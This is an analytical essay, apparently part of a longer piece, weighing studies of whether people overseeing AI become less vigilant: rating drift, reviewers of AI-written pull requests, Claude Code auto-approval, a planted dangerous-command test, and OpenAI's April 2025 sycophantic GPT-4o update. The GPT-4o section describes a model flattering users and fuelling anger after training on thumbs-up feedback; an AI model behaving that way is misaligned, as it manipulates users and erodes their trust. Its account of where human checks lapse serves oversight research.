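In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) recruited 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea written by a person. The human idea was the same both times, and participants did not know that it would return, so any general change in its score had to come from the raters.

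The average score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the experiment did not establish that judgments drifted in one direction, despite the paper's title. The average rose under every method the researchers tried for handling outliers, but the rise was statistically significant under only some of them.

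The ratings were unstable. The researchers calculated that one person's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before they could be confident that her opinion had changed. But unstable ratings don't show that the raters' standards drifted in one direction. If half the raters go up two points and the other half go down two, the average standard stays the same, and a system trained on the average loses little.

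Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings. The tuned system chose the AI ideas for the second round, and these seemed to be an improvement until the researchers adjusted for the change in the unchanged idea's score. Such an adjustment is sound in principle, because if an unchanged answer gains 0.44 points and a new release scores only 0.3 points higher than the old one, the release has probably got worse. But here the unchanged idea's rise may be chance, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that the tuning achieved nothing.

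The AI's output changed by design in this study, and the experiment measured the raters' standard but did not clearly show that it changed. If it did, the raters became more lenient, which could lead people to overlook misconduct. However, they were judging quality, and they did not see a series of gradually worsening ideas. The researchers suggest several other explanations, including greater familiarity with the rating scales and contrast with the AI ideas seen in between.

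### Reviewers of AI-written code

Open-source software projects have a much larger record of people approving an AI's work. To change a project's code, a contributor submits a pull request, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents over seven months of 2025.

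Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier halves to 36.8 per cent in the later ones. About 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so, and the rest did not change. Yu and colleagues also report a larger rise, from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. The comparison of halves is safer, because the larger figure pools everyone's reviews and may give too much weight to the few people who reviewed a great deal.

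Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that this is evidence of habituation, meaning that reviewers had stopped looking closely. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as carefully as before.

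This reasoning treats comments as a measure of inspection, but people mostly comment on code when they find something to say. Reviewers who read every line would also approve more and write less if the code had improved. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which draws on the same collection of pull requests, half the comments are 11 words or shorter and reviewers differ widely in what they comment on, so the wording of comments reveals little about effort. The paper also finds rising approval, but because of the shared data, this isn't independent confirmation.

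Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Later pull requests were about the same size as earlier ones. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But better AI code would have produced the same contrast, and the companies behind all four main agents updated them during 2025.

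The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time passing, and attributed the rise to experience. The two are difficult to separate within one person's record, because each additional review also happens later.

As the researchers acknowledge, they had no measure of the code's quality. The study therefore measured decisions, and neither the AI's behaviour nor the reviewers' standard. Hiding a known fault in some of the pull requests would have helped, because the competing explanations make different predictions about it:

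| What changed | Approvals | Comments | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code improved | Rise | Fall | Reviewers catch as many as before |
| Reviewers look less carefully | Rise | Fall | Reviewers miss more |
| Reviewers tolerate more | Rise | Fall | Reviewers notice them and approve anyway |

Nothing in the study suggests that the code got worse, so the rise in approval is not evidence of a slippery-slope effect.

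### Users who let the agent run

Anthropic's study of autonomy covers its coding agent, Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had not simply become less vigilant. They stepped in during about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping). Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

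The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the same figures less favorably. Its heading for this part of the study was that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

The interruption figures do not show which of the two readings is correct. An increase might only reflect the switch to automatic approval, since users who approve each step can object by refusing rather than interrupting. Suppose people always interrupted 1 per cent of turns under manual approval and 21 per cent under automatic approval, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns. Moving from 20 to 40 per cent automatic sessions would then raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 per cent, even though users' habits had not changed. Tracking the same users' interruption rates over their time with the product, separately for each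 kind of session, would be more informative.

Turn length also affects the comparison, because an agent that doesn't stop for permission can do more before its turn ends. Experienced users interrupted nearly twice as often per turn as beginners, but if their turns contained twice as many actions, they would have interrupted slightly less often per action.

Users interrupt agents mainly for reasons other than misconduct. In a sample of interruptions that Anthropic had Claude classify, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. A user can watch closely for wasted time and still fail to notice an agent exceeding its authority.

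The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The automatic-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who used an agent that often may have been more willing to trust it on their first day than people who tried it a few times and left.

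Some evidence suggests that trusting the agent more was reasonable. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The study recorded what users did, but did not measure whether their standard for acceptable behaviour had changed.

The two readings are also compatible, because a user can sensibly stop checking an AI's actions and then miss later drift in its behavior. Suppose that checking an action takes two minutes and always reveals a harmful one, and that repairing the damage from a harmful action takes five hours. Checking saves time on average if more than one action in 150 is harmful. A user whose agent does harm once in 1,000 actions is therefore right to stop checking. If a later version does harm once in 50, she should start again, but because she no longer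 checks, she may learn of the change only from the damage.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the request.

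The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. This is the clearest sign in these studies that approvers get worse at catching a bad case of known severity. It suggests that the testers gradually became less careful while the AI's behaviour appeared harmless until the planted command.

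The exact figures may not be reliable. Anthropic published them in an announcement that it would replace most manual approval with an automatic check, so poor human performance helped its case. The announcement does not give the number of testers in the early and late groups or specify whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who hurry get through more requests and might have missed the command at any point in the session. All the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose.

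The vendor also recorded only whether each tester approved the command, so the results don't show which testers didn't read or understand it and which saw the danger but assumed it didn't matter in a test.

Most of the failure had little to do with the length of the session, since about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early on. If habituation caused the entire fall from 17 to 5 per cent in the share who did not approve it, habituation accounts for 12 percentage points. The habits and expectations testers had before they began must account for much more.

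This matters for the slippery-slope effect because the change was abrupt. After a run of harmless requests, a dangerous command ought to stand out, as the first inflated estimate did for the abrupt group in the penny-jar experiment. Yet the testers who had seen the most harmless requests were the least likely to object. Inattention explains this better than a reference point that moves with experience. It also limits how much further harm gradual change can do, because if only 5 per cent of people catch a sudden danger, a gradual approach to it can lower the catch rate by at most 5 points.

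People may pay more attention when a decision looks important. In ordinary use, developers approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. This is only weak evidence, because plans probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do, and approving 97 per cent of commands would be reasonable if that many were fine.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

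The best-known abrupt change in an AI system's behaviour occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

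Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive metrics over the testers' vague unease.

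The company started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

So within about three days, the public exposed a change that had passed every formal check. This fits the idea that people notice abrupt changes, but the public also had a great advantage in numbers over a single approver, such as an auditor or a code reviewer. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints, even though almost everyone had noticed nothing or not minded.

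The people in the trial saw the same new behaviour and apparently approved of it. Someone who rates one flattering answer may enjoy it, and find the flattery tiresome only after a week. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which fits that explanation. Longer exposure to this kind of behaviour may make people less tolerant of it, the opposite of what Effron found for descriptions of wrongdoing.

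The change may also have been less abrupt than the timetable implies. Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's personality. If he was right, an earlier update had already moved the model in the same direction, but the outcry came only after the next one. A slippery-slope account would predict roughly this response to a small first step, but people would also have responded this way if the first step was too small to bother them.

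The AI's behaviour clearly changed in this episode, but nobody measured whether users' or testers' standards changed too. There was also no slower version of the update for comparison, so the episode cannot show how long people would have tolerated the same flattery if it had built up over a year.

OpenAI's update is a partial example of the feedback loop described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Users' approval thus helped make the model worse, but the loop did not close, because users objected to the result.

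OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. These tests can catch slow drift in the AI as well as sudden changes, provided the company keeps the questions and passing score the same and compares each release with a fixed early version, not just the previous one.
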